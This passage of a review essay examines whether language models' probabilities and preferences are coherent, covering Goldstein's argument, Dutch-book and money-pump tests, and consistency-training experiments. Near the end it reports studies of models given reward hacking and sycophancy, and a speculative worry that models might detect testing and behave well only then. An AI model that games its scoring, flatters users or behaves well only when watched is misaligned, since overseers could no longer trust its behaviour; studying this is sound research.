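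Qian and He report that longer reasoning helps, but with diminishing returns. They varied its length in only three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. On school math problems, the risk for one of them, Tülu 3 8B, was 0.080 with no reasoning, 0.456 with 64 tokens and 0.107 with 2,048. The first figure is probably low because the model solved few problems without reasoning, not because it was reliable. Average scores on the two easier sets of math problems improved little after about 1,000 tokens. On MathArena, longer reasoning raised the risk, because the models occasionally found a right answer but their average accuracy stayed near zero.

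### Which errors shrink

Errors have shrunk most on questions where a model can calculate the answer from the prompt. These include the bat problem and choices between gambles with different average payoffs, where the order of the options hardly affected reasoning models. Scale alone has also reduced some inconsistencies. The larger models in Zhu and Griffiths's study came closer to satisfying the probability identities, and Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in larger models.

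Making models larger or having them reason has not reliably removed errors on questions that call for an estimate or a preference. Reasoning models still changed their advice when the prompt stated the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, and leading models still put higher prices on gambles they had rejected than on the ones they had chosen. Progress on trick questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's preferences have become more consistent.

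## Is inconsistency unavoidable in a system trained to predict text?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that no amount of scale will make language models fully consistent. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected value, while a next-word predictor picks the likeliest description of an action. Goldstein's argument rests on four premises:

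- The model assigns a probability to every possible next word.
- It answers with the likeliest word, or draws a word at random according to those probabilities.
- The probabilities respect meaning, so that "yes" to "Is A true?" is as likely as "no" to "Is A not true?". Goldstein calls this semantic coherence and treats it as a requirement of ideal rationality.
- The model is uncertain, meaning that it spreads its probability over several answers.

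Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the model divides its confidence between three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The most likely answers are incoherent when taken together, even though each hypothesis is coherent. Hypotheses 2 and 3 disagree about A and about B, so the most likely answers to those two questions come from hypothesis 1. But hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30% for "A or B", and together they outweigh hypothesis 1, so 30% is the most likely answer to that question. At these prices, the model pays $70 in total for $100 tickets on A and on B and sells a $100 ticket on "A or B" for $30, so it loses $40 whatever happens.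 A person with the same uncertainty would answer with the weighted averages of the hypotheses' probabilities, which are coherent.

Preferences can become inconsistent in the same way. If the model divides its probability between several transitive rankings, its likeliest answers for each pair can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, as majority choices can when rankings are drawn at random. A trader can then take money from a model that always gives its likeliest answer by charging it for each swap around the cycle. Sampling answers at random doesn't prevent such losses, because the model may then pay to swap A for B in one conversation and B for A in the next.

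### Three ways out

Goldstein considers three replies. One is to ask all the questions in a single conversation. If the model's earlier answers of 30% for A and 40% for B are in the conversation, it can work out that "A or B" must get 70%. Each conversation might then contain an agent with its own consistent beliefs, even though the underlying model has none. The incoherence Andrews and Sarkar found almost vanished when they put all 14 events in one prompt, as expected if this reply is right.

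Another reply is that the model has coherent internal beliefs that its answers don't express. Goldstein objects that a belief is partly defined by how it combines with desires to produce action. A model's internal probabilities select words without involving any desire, and the resulting actions are still incoherent.

In the last reply, the model gives up semantic coherence or uncertainty. A model that has answered "no" to both A and B could put all its probability on "no" for "A or B" as well. Its answers would be consistent, but it would predict human text badly, since people who accept A usually also accept "A or B". Goldstein expects training for accurate prediction to work against this.

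Goldstein does not conclude that language models have no beliefs or desires. Most theories of the mind allow for some incoherence, and people's preferences may be intransitive too. But we can usually explain people's errors as noise or specific biases on top of a tendency to pursue what they want, whereas we can explain a model's output by its word probabilities, without referring to beliefs or desires. Goldstein thinks this casts serious doubt on whether models have either, and that much depends on how common the contradictions are. The contrast with people is weaker than it looks, since we can also explain what people do in terms of neurons, and few people take that to rule out beliefs.

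Goldstein suggests that being as coherent as people might be enough. GPT-5 would do well by that standard. It committed far fewer conjunction fallacies than people did, although it could see some of its earlier answers. In later work, Goldstein and Levinstein still call instability across prompts potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They count coding agents, which plan, test and revise over many steps, as evidence for that idea, and regard the question as open.

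### Must uncertainty lead to contradiction?

Goldstein's examples show that uncertainty can produce contradictions, but they don't show that it must. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the most likely answer for every pair matches that ranking, so no cycle can occur. There may also be no cycle when no ranking has a majority. Suppose the model gives 40% probability to the ranking A, B, C, 30% to B, A, C and 30% to B, C, A. The most likely answers are then B over A, B over C and A over C, which are transitive.

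The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority choices cannot form a cycle if the options lie along a line, such as levels of spending, and every ranking has a favorite level and places the others lower the farther they are from it in either direction. This holds however many rankings there are, which contradicts Goldstein's claim that a cycle is guaranteed once the model spreads its probability over enough of them.

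The premise of uncertainty also depends on how developers train the model. Goldstein defends it on the grounds that human text is varied, so a good predictor has to spread probability across different continuations. But training after the text-prediction stage can reward the best answer instead of the typical mix of answers. A model could then calculate the weighted average, 21%, internally and put nearly all its probability on that number. Goldstein mentions this possibility but thinks next-word prediction works against it.

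Andrews and Sarkar's results suggest that at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B, was not very uncertain, since it nearly always repeated its answers from run to run. If a model's probabilities are semantically coherent and three answers each have more than a two-thirds chance, at least one of its hypotheses must contain all three, because the hypotheses that conflict with any of them have a total probability below 100%. Each hypothesis is coherent, so the three answers would be too. GPT-OSS-120B's answers were mostly settled but still incoherent, so its probabilities were not semantically coherent, and most of its incoherence must have had a different cause from the one Goldstein describes.

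Written reasoning reduces the difference between predicting likely words and choosing valuable actions. Once a model has correctly calculated the average payoffs of two gambles in writing, the most likely next words name the better one. This fits how reasoning models chose between gambles, but written reasoning helps less when there is nothing to calculate, because the reasoning may differ each time.

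Goldstein's title is about ideal rationality, so even a tiny contradiction would support it. The size of the contradictions matters more in practice, and Andrews and Sarkar found that it varies widely among systems that all generate text word by word. Potash asked questions in separate conversations, where Goldstein expects the most inconsistency, and found no detectable persistent incoherence in Claude Opus 5.5.

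### Consistent authors, inconsistent majority

*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) had already offered an explanation of why a model's answers to related questions might be inconsistent. The explanation comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual opinions. Suppose three authors write about a new drug.

| | The drug is safe | The drug works | The drug is safe and works |
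|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Author 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each author is consistent, but one majority accepts that the drug is safe, another accepts that it works, and a third denies that it is both. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. A model that learned only how often authors assert each sentence, and not how the sentences are connected, would reproduce the contradiction. Goldstein's circular preferences have the same structure, with rankings in place of authors. The Bayesian Sampler, by contrast, explains incoherence without any disagreement between sources.

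Betz and Richardson trained 120 small models on texts by groups of 5, 15 or 25 simulated authors, written in the same kind of invented language as in their 2023 study. When nearly all the authors had expressed a view on a sentence, the model's probability for it was close to the share who agreed. Some models broke up to one in five of the transitivity constraints the researchers checked. Models tended to break more of these constraints when the authors' vote shares also broke more of them, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson take this as strong evidence for their account because they see no alternative explanation. But the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation between models, and the researchers leave open whether their account applies to large models trained on natural language.

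Vote shares can also be consistent when majority opinions are not. In the drug example, the shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are coherent probabilities because each is the chance that an author picked at random would say yes. The contradiction appears only when someone rounds each share to "yes" or "no".

Betz and Richardson's measure blurs this distinction. It takes three sentences that cannot all be true and counts a violation if the two lowest probabilities add up to more than 1. One of their examples of a violation has probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. But these probabilities are coherent if exactly one of the sentences must be false, and the chances that it is the first, second or third are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reported violations can therefore include coherent probabilities.

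Overconfidence can turn coherent vote shares into incoherent probabilities. Most of the models gave more extreme probabilities than the vote shares before they trained on their own texts, as the Rankers later did. Suppose the vote shares are 2/3 for each of two claims and 1/3 for both being true. A model that turned these shares into 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would be incoherent, because if two claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that both are true must be at least 0.8.

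Dragonevskiy shows that a perfect text predictor can contradict itself even without rounding or overconfidence. Suppose two authors disagree about a claim, and the one who accepts it writes 70% of the formal texts and 30% of the casual ones. The best prediction gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after a casual one. A bettor can buy a bet on the claim for 0.30 in casual language, sell it back for 0.70 in formal language and keep 0.40 whether or not the claim is true.

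Both numbers are reasonable predictions about text, because style is evidence of who is writing, but a user's choice of style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. More data and a larger model would not remove the difference, because text prediction never rewards a model for giving one claim the same probability in both styles. Dragonevskiy therefore attributes the inconsistency to the training objective, not the architecture. This claim is easier to defend than Goldstein's, and it implies that training with an additional objective could reduce the inconsistency.

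### The pull of likely text

A model's accuracy also depends on how common the text it has to read or write is. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, tested five models on 11 tasks, many of which have a single correct answer that anyone could find by following a rule. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, likely version | Accuracy, unlikely version |
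|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Put a sentence into a cipher | The sentence supplied | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

The letters of a cipher fully determine the message, so a model should decode uncommon kinds of sentences as well as common ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that next-word prediction still affects models' performance on tasks such as this, which have little to do with it. They claim only that unlikely text is harder for models, not that models cannot handle it.

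This could help explain framing effects. People who write about a 40% chance of failure probably advise caution more often than people who write about a 60% chance of success, so a cautious reply may be more likely to follow the first wording. McCoy and colleagues did not test this, since their tasks involved no preferences. They found that the likelihood of the input mattered less than the likelihood of the answer. If the same holds for advice, the effect of a wording will depend more on the replies that usually follow it than on how rare it is.

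The 2024 experiments did not examine the effects of later training. A follow-up by the same team, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On many of the tasks, o1 did much better than earlier models, but it was still sensitive to the likelihood of text in the same ways, though less strongly.

### Do the norms apply at all?

A model that reproduces the contradictions in its training text may be doing what its developers trained it to do. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish irrational systems, which break norms that apply to them, from arational ones, such as toasters, to which the norms do not apply.

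They argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are not beliefs, because they serve their purpose whenever they help predict the text, even if they are false. The model is therefore neither rational nor irrational. Training it to be truthful can give its internal states a new purpose and turn them into beliefs. Choosing the training text for its truth, or connecting the model to the world through a camera, might do the same.

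If a model is meant to give true answers, its probabilities should be coherent, because incoherent ones are less accurate than they could be. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Whichever is true, the squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.50 in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth is.

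To apply this norm, Hofweber and colleagues need a number for how strongly a model believes a claim p. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all replies that agree, a(p), and of all replies that disagree, d(p). The degree of belief is

a(p) / (a(p) + d(p)).

If a model has a 45% chance of agreeing with a claim, a 15% chance of disagreeing and a 40% chance of evading the question, its degree of belief in the claim is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. This definition does not require the degrees of belief in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, so a model can have degrees of belief and still be incoherent.

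This internal number can differ from the probability written in the model's answer, as Li and colleagues showed in a test of Qwen3.8-27B. Hofweber and colleagues favor the internal numbers, but most users see only the written ones.

On one view, conditionalization does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system that cannot perceive the world. Goldstein and Levinstein, however, hold that models do update their beliefs within a conversation.

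Andrews and Sarkar instead treat coherence as a property of responses. On their view, two answers of 0.6 contradict each other whether or not the model believes anything. *From Prompts to Posteriors* adds that the axioms apply to probabilities of events. If a model's numbers belong to particular descriptions instead, no event has a single probability for the axioms to constrain. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares the problem to one social scientists face when they study unfamiliar cultures. It recommends their pragmatic methods for deciding when to call strange behavior irrational and when to explain it in other terms.

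Hofweber and colleagues note that contradictory answers from today's models are hard to interpret, because a model may be failing to be truthful or may be successfully imitating contradictory text. They propose training models from scratch on text whose coherence researchers control. They report that in related experiments, the models' internal probabilities tracked how incoherent the training text was. They take this as largely favorable to the idea that norms of rationality have an effect, but a model that only imitated its training text would show the same pattern.

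A better test would start with two copies of a model trained on the same contradictory text. Researchers would train one copy to be truthful and the other to be, for example, concise, without rewarding either for coherence. They would then compare how coherent the copies' answers about new claims were. If only the truthful copy became more coherent, training for truthfulness would have an effect that imitation cannot explain.

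Researchers could also look for an internal state that controls a model's yes-or-no answers, stated probabilities and bets about a claim, however someone words the question. If altering that state changed all of these together, it would function much like a belief. If the model instead had a separate number for each wording, researchers could describe its responses without attributing a belief to it. These experiments could show whether models have belief-like states, but whether such states ought to be coherent is a philosophical question.

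## Can prompting or training make models consistent?

Researchers can try to make a model more consistent by correcting its finished answers, changing the prompt, altering its internal activations, or training it further. Correcting finished answers is the simplest approach because it does not require access to the model's internals.

### Correcting the answers

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its complement. The two add up to 1.2, which is 0.2 too much. Subtracting half the excess from each gives the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5.

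Dragonevskiy extends an earlier theorem to prove that moving answers to the nearest coherent set lowers their total squared error by at least the sum of the squared changes, whatever the truth is. Here each of the two answers moves by 0.1, so the error must fall by at least 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

The guarantee covers the total but not each answer. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to a true claim and 0.4 to its negation:

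| | Claim (true) | Negation (false) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 (error 0.04) | 0.4 (error 0.16) | 0.20 |
| After | 0.7 (error 0.09) | 0.3 (error 0.09) | 0.18 |

Someone who asked only about the claim now gets a worse answer. This may help explain why Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from ArbitrageForecaster, a system they built to correct its own forecasts. It takes a question, generates logically related ones and asks GPT-4o-mini for a forecast on each. It then treats the forecasts as prices and calculates where a trader would move them to guarantee the largest profit. The resulting prices are coherent, and the system returns the one for the original question.

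One round of correction does not make the system consistent, because it corrects each answer using a different set of related questions. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording, and 0.7 to a rewording of that rewording. The system pairs each question with its own rewording, so it answers about 0.55 to the original and 0.65 to the first rewording. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the correction up to four times. For a rule that links two questions, each round can double the number of forecasts behind an answer, so four rounds can require 16 forecasts.

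Inconsistency on the corrected rule fell further with each round. The improvement was largest for negation, smaller for rewording and smallest for the law of total probability. Correcting for negation and rewording together improved both, but the system did not reliably do better on rules it had not corrected for.

Dragonevskiy also tried correcting answers without any training, using 412 factual claims and a small Qwen model. Adjusting the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1 raised the share of correct yes-or-no answers from 52.7% to 61.2%. Adjusting the probabilities of the same claim in two formats to be equal lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns squared error. If a model gives a true claim 0.6 in one format and 0.3 in the other, averaging them to 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.65 to 0.605, but both answers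 are now below 0.5 and therefore wrong.

Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, showed that a bettor could exploit language models' incoherent probabilities with Dutch books and their circular preferences with money pumps. According to Andrews, they also reduced these weaknesses by processing the models' outputs.

Circular preferences are harder to correct than inconsistent probabilities because there may be several equally small corrections. If a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, reversing any one of the three choices produces a consistent ranking. The strength of each preference can help decide which to reverse. If the model makes these choices 90%, 80% and 55% of the time, reversing the last one overrides the weakest preference. But this gives no reason to think the user would want the resulting ranking.

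Software can also spread an error while enforcing consistency, as when it applies Bayes' rule exactly to a model's mistaken likelihoods.

### Changing the prompt and the activations

Stating both the chance of success and the chance of failure removed most of the framing effect in Zhang and colleagues' advice study. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) shows a related problem in tests of fairness between demographic groups, where a model may seem fair when a prompt says "A is better than B" but not when it says "B is worse than A". Existing methods reduced the average bias but often left the difference between framings. The method proposed in the paper adds the alternative framing, generates a guideline and has the model revise its answer.

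With *DeFrame*, the rate of harmful replies differed between framings by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points across eight models, compared with 1.7 to 7.8 points with one of the comparison methods. Part of the improvement comes from having fewer harmful replies overall, since two rates near zero cannot differ much.

General advice is less reliable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B with and without instructions such as to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. The effect depended on the type of bias:

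| Type of bias | Example | Measure | Change with advice, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Picking whichever option comes first | Position independence | +40.5 |
| Social | Filling gaps in a story with stereotypes | Accuracy | +5.9 |
| Information processing | Preferring the product listed first | Accuracy | −1.1 |
| Judgment | Shifting an estimate toward an irrelevant number | Accuracy | −4.4 |

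The first row overstates how well the advice worked. Position independence is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the share of questions on which the model picks the first option. Without advice, p was about 78%, which gives a score of 0.44. By Huang and colleagues' figures, random choice would pick the first option 36.8% of the time and score only 0.74, while a model that picked it half the time would score a perfect 1. The advice clearly changed the models' choices, but a high score does not mean that position had stopped affecting them.

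Huang and colleagues also changed the two open-weight models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. For each bias, they averaged the differences in activations between prompts that encouraged the bias and prompts that warned against it. This average gave them a direction, and they subtracted a multiple of it from the activations while the model answered.

This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama's average score on 25 other benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point, but Qwen's fell by 19.0 points under the correction for judgment biases and 10.8 points under the one for information processing.

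There is little evidence that the reduction came from removing the biases. Subtracting random directions also reduced biased answers, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better, so most of the reduction could have come from disrupting the model's usual way of answering. The researchers also chose the best of 93 combinations of layer and strength for each bias, with 100 questions per type, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

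### Penalties that need no correct answers

Training usually scores each answer separately, so it never penalizes two answers for contradicting each other. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring groups of answers together, for example with 0 for a consistent group and −1 for an inconsistent one. They describe three ways to use such a score:

- A hard constraint allows only consistent answers. This is difficult to build into training, so in practice software discards inconsistent answers as the model produces them.
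- A penalty subtracts something from the model's training score for each inconsistency, and a weight sets how much consistency counts against the other goals.
- A projection finds the consistent pattern of answers closest to the model's current one and trains the model toward it. Researchers often approximate this by sampling many answers and training on the consistent ones.

In earlier work related to the third approach, Betz and Richardson used self-training, in which small models learned from texts they had generated from their own beliefs.

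A general score does not specify which relations between answers to require. Andrews takes them from representation theorems, which state exactly when some probability distribution or utility function can explain an agent's behavior. A researcher would generate synthetic problems, collect the model's answers and compute how far they are from fitting any such explanation, without needing to know the right answers. This distance is the penalty, which for probabilities is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee and for purchases is 1 minus the CCEI.

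Andrews's third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose an agent buys tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry:

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the bundle from round 1 would have cost 8 in round 2, more than the agent had. But no single belief about the weather explains them. If an extra dollar is worth no more to the agent than the previous one, buying more rain tickets at twice the price in round 1 makes sense only if the agent believes rain is at least twice as probable as dry weather, while the purchases in round 2 make sense only if it believes dry weather is at least twice as probable as rain.

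Andrews measures the size of such a contradiction by counting one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger when multiplied by a factor e. In the example, the contradiction remains for any e above 0.5 and disappears at 0.5, because half of 4 is not more than 2 and half of 2 is not more than 1. The penalty is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

This penalty also applies to some reasonable agents, including one who needs money more when it rains and one who dislikes unknown odds. Andrews acknowledges this and points to weaker standards that allow both. The paper offers no experiments, and Andrews knew of no one who had applied the joint test of beliefs and preferences to a language model. To make the training harder to satisfy by accident, Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways, so that contradictory answers across descriptions also count, and having another model search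 for problems that expose violations.

### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy's main experiments tested a penalty of this kind on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to train many times. The control runs trained the model to judge whether factual statements were true. The other runs added a penalty equal to the guaranteed profit of a trader who could bet on a claim against its negation, or on one claim in two formats, a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question. If the model gives probabilities p and q to a claim and its negation, the trader makes |p + q − 1|/2 per unit staked, so answers of 0.6 and 0.6 bring a penalty of 0.1.

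The penalty cut the typical profit on negations from 0.331 in the control runs to 0.003. But in two of the four penalized runs, the model became consistent by becoming less accurate, and it did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability near 0.5. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but bore little relation to whether the claims were true.

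This happened even though the model was also learning facts, so rewarding accuracy somewhere in training was not enough. In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added a squared-error penalty on the claims that the trader could bet on, wherever the truth was known. These are the averages for the untrained model and for ten runs of each kind:

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts, trader and accuracy penalty |
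|---|---|---|---|
| Profit on a claim and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit on one claim in two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Correct answers on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct answers on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Eight of the ten runs met the standard for avoiding collapse, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The accuracy penalty may not be the only reason, because this experiment also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and consistency. That procedure can discard a collapsed version.

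Further runs used the accuracy penalty alone, to separate its effect from the trader's. The profit on negations fell to 0.118, more than half of the fall achieved with both, and adding the trader removed almost all of the remaining profit. The profit across formats was 0.137, slightly higher than in the control runs, so the improvement across formats came from the trader.

The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The profit across formats fell from 0.125 to 0.061, and accuracy on new facts was 82.2%, compared with 77.6% in the control runs. Qwen2.5-7B was less stable. Its profit on negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of four runs collapsed, with 51.3% accuracy on facts. Four later runs with different penalty weights avoided this, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

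In these experiments, a program told the trader which claims were logically related. Outside an experiment, something would have to find those relations. Dragonevskiy therefore trained a small network to divide its stakes between four real contradictions and four decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on the real contradictions, up from about 50%. Training the Qwen model against this network worked about as well as training it against the original trader.

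### Consistency without accuracy

The collapsed runs show why consistency is a poor goal on its own. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes Paleka and colleagues' tests of negation, rewording and total probability, though it fails their product rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A forecaster can pass every coherence test by choosing any one complete account of the future and giving a probability of 1 to everything in it and 0 to everything else. Similarly, a model can make consistent purchases by splitting every budget evenly.

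Confidence can make a model look better than it is. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B scored almost perfectly on Dragonevskiy's main measure of coherence, but its probabilities were near 0 or 1 on most items, including those about invented people and places. SmolLM3, a model from another family, was much more confident about real subjects than invented ones, as it should be. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of the apparent improvement in larger Qwen models is greater dogmatism.

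Pres and colleagues expect similar failures in ordinary text, where a model might avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that it says nothing useful. They recommend training for consistency together with helpfulness and specificity, or limiting how far consistency training can move a model from its earlier behavior. They do not want perfect consistency, and they do not settle when consistency would make a model too rigid.

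Training can also strengthen a fault that is already consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested models that they had deliberately given four kinds of bad behavior. Consistency training reduced some, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But it increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

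Consistency training can reduce or reinforce sycophancy, depending on what changes between the prompts. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy as a form of inconsistency. If the user's opinion changes from one prompt to the next, a sycophantic model changes its answer, and training can penalize that change. If only the wording changes, the model flatters the user every time, and consistency training reinforces the flattery. Africa and Mani recommend dealing with sycophancy before consistency training and testing for harmful behavior again afterwards. Because they induced the faults artificially, their results may not carry over to faults that arise in ordinary training.

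Someone also has to decide which prompts should receive the same answer. Pres and colleagues argue that this is easier than writing correct answers and that language models can do much of the judging. Yet the framing experiments show that it can be hard to write two versions of a problem that convey the same information. If a judge wrongly treated two versions as equivalent, the model would be trained to ignore a relevant difference.

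Pres and colleagues also worry, more speculatively, that strong pressure to be consistent could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself. This might help the model recognize when someone is testing it and behave well only then. They do not consider this worry decisive, because a model that describes its own behavior accurately should also be easier to oversee.

### Do the gains carry over?

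Dragonevskiy tested two patterns that the trader had never bet on. The first was chains such as "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C", which together entail that A is taller than C. The average profit on these was 0.0036 before training, rose to 0.020 in the runs that learned only facts, and fell to 0.0015 in the runs with both penalties. Training with both penalties therefore prevented the increase seen in the facts-only runs, but there was little inconsistency to remove before training. The second pattern was the probability that two claims are both true. In the version without the accuracy penalty, the average profit on these was 0.069, almost the same as the 0.070 before training.

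Training carried over better to a new wording. Dragonevskiy trained Phi-3.5 on a Russian phrase for "it is not the case that", then tested it on one for "it is false that". The profit on the new phrase was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 in the control runs. That was still hundreds of times the near-zero profit on the trained phrase, so some of the learning was tied to particular words. All these tests used short sentences built from templates.

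Rewarding accuracy does not reliably improve every kind of consistency either. The small Qwen model trained on forecasting questions became more consistent overall but less consistent on negations. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) had more success by training models to imitate the predictions of a Bayesian program, and that the improvement carried over to new tasks. That method requires a program that can calculate the right answers for the training problems.

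Pres and colleagues hope that training on many kinds of consistency will teach models to be consistent in general, much as training on varied instructions teaches them to follow new ones. Neither Dragonevskiy nor Paleka and colleagues tested whether more coherent probabilities lead to more consistent choices. Buchanan and Foster's work gives some reason for doubt. They trained Llama to be more risk-averse, which set its attitude to risk precisely but made it slightly less consistent on other tests. A direct experiment would train a model only against Dutch books, then give it budgets to divide, gambles to price and the same decision in two framings.
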